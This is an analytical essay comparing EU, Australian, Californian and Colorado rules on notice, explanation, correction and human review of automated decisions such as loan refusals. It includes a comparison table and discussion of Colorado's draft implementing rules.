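When Article 86 of the EU AI Act takes effect, it will reach further than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer makes *on the basis of* a system's output. A loan applicant can therefore ask for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider it. Article 22 of the GDPR does, though only where a machine decided alone or produced a score on which the decision strongly depended. If the loan officer seriously considered the model's score along with other evidence, the applicant would get reasons but no right to a review. She could take the reasons to a regulator, or to court if the lender broke some other law, but a merely mistaken refusal usually breaks none.

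Verification is also weaker than the amount of documentation suggests. Developers of credit models assess their own compliance before putting the models on the market, and no outside body has to approve the result. An authority can demand the documentation later, but until then the model may not have been audited.

A lender that deploys a model it bought may also struggle to state the main elements of a particular refusal if the developer's instructions describe the model only in general terms. The developer's technical documentation might help, but the Act requires it for the authorities, not for the applicant.

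### Notice without a remedy in Australia

A new duty under Australia's Privacy Act starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation has a computer program use personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such a decision. The organisation's privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions, separating those the program makes alone from those it contributes to.

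Our lender could comply with a few lines stating, for example, that a program uses income, debts and payment history in deciding loan applications. Every applicant would read the same lines, even after a refusal. The duty creates no right to reasons, a review or an opt-out.

Australians can already see and correct the personal information an organisation holds about them, so an applicant could still find the income figure that was $6,000 too low. The new entry might prompt her to look. But the lender would decide whether to reconsider the refusal, unless some other law applied. Of the five laws in the table, this one is the clearest example of notice without a remedy.

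### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules come under the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. A Californian business must give notice before it uses an automated system for a significant decision. Afterwards, a person can ask what the system was for, how it processed her information, what output it produced (including the score), and how the business used that output. This goes well beyond the Australian duty.

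Under these rules, a business can either let people opt out of automated processing beforehand or let them appeal afterwards to a human with authority to overturn the decision. If it chooses the opt-out, an applicant has to object before she knows what the decision will be. If she stays in and is wrongly refused, she can learn her score but has no right to appeal under these rules.

Employers and colleges in California can sometimes avoid both. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for systems that only assess someone's ability to perform, for a hiring or admission decision, provided that they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. In effect, the state lets a claim about the whole system replace individual challenges, although a system with a good overall record can still misjudge a particular candidate. If employers check their own systems, candidates don't get an independent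 audit in place of an individual challenge.

The rules also cover relatively few decisions. A system is covered only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. It isn't covered if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses below certain size thresholds are exempt. So is much of the personal data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so our applicant might get nothing from these rules even though they list lending as a covered decision.

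### Colorado's review and the dispute over reasons

Some reports about Colorado's law were out of date when they appeared. On 8 June 2026, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) gave the start date of the state's 2024 AI act, but the governor had signed a replacement on 14 May and the 2024 act never took effect. Duties under the new law begin on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay them, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

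Colorado's law covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and several other matters, even if a person makes the final choice. The official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), lists a notice before use, a plain-language description within 30 days of an adverse decision, access to personal data, correction of factual errors, and meaningful human review.

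The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as it stood on 6 May, defines human review in unusually demanding terms. The reviewer must have training and authority to override the decision, consider the relevant available evidence, understand the main factors behind the system's output, and not simply default to it. A loan applicant with rent receipts could do well under this standard. However, the lender has to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A lender facing 3,000 requests might claim that reviewing them all would not be commercially reasonable.

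Under the 6 May text, the description must cover the decision and the system's role in it. The text doesn't mention the reasons for the decision, so whether applicants get usable ones depends on the rules the state's Attorney General must adopt before 1 January 2027.

A first draft, from August, would have required companies to give the principal reasons for a decision (Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026)). Citing "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough. A company that relied on a score would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it, for example a risk score of 82 out of 100 based on rental history and credit score.

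But the draft also treated "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on a revised draft of 6 October, explains the problem with such reasons in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A rejected job applicant who hears only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If he hears that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, he can dispute the four months or argue that the employer misapplied the requirement.

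Businesses objected that the October draft asked for too much. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said that disclosing scores could let people reverse-engineer a model and that companies can't trace every source of their data by name. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules.

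The October draft would presume that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw's best argument is that a careful reviewer and an accurate system will often agree without one influencing the other. That's true, but the company can rebut the presumption with records of an independent review. A lender can keep such records much more easily than an applicant can prove what a loan officer was thinking.

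Colorado handles secrecy less well than the EU. The 6 May text lets a company withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the consumer that it is doing so. The company doesn't have to show the material to a regulator or court first, as the EU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling would require. Consumers can't sue under the new law itself, which leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. Until 2030, the Attorney General has to give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. An applicant who doubts a trade secret claim can complain, but has no direct way to get it checked.

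She also can't demand that the lender correct a prediction or score, because the right of correction covers only factual data. That is defensible, since a score isn't a recorded fact that a payslip could disprove. But if her file is accurate and the score is wrong, the human review is her only way to challenge it.

### When a human takes part

The laws differ most when a model scores an applicant and a loan officer decides. Suppose our lender's officer considers both the 85% score and the rest of the file, then refuses the loan. Assume each law covers the lender and is fully in force.

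| Law | What the applicant gets if the model decides alone | What she gets if the officer genuinely decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Reasons and a review | Her data, but no right to a review |
| EU AI Act | An explanation | An explanation |
| Colorado | A description, correction and a review | The same, if the score affected the outcome |
| California | Her score, and either an opt-out or an appeal | Nothing under these rules |
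| Australia | A general entry in the privacy policy | The same, if the score contributed substantially and directly |

The GDPR and California's rules treat human involvement before a decision as a replacement for human review afterwards, but only a reviewer on appeal sees what the applicant sends in. If our lender had staff check every refusal before sending it, California's rules would probably no longer cover the lender. The staff would catch some mistakes, but applicants would lose the right to appeal with rent receipts that the lender had never asked for.

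This is the clearest gap left by merging the three requirements. The GDPR's shared phrase "the logic involved" left another gap. The Court of Justice has partly closed it by specifying what a person can learn about her own case.

Separating the duties also leaves gaps. The AI Act requires detailed documentation for authorities and a short explanation for the applicant, but doesn't require anyone to check the explanation against the documentation. Australia requires only the notice. Legislators can evidently write the duties separately, which supports the view that the requirements are distinct, but a lender can then fulfil every duty that applies to it without correcting a mistaken refusal.

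Voluntary commitments don't fill these gaps, because the audits that six US companies have promised cover model safety, not individual decisions. The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet case comes closer to filling them, and Colorado could adopt a similar one. A lender that withholds its reasons as a trade secret would have to show them to the Attorney General, who would decide how much the applicant may see. The applicant could then base an objection on the actual reasons, and the human reviewer would have to answer it.
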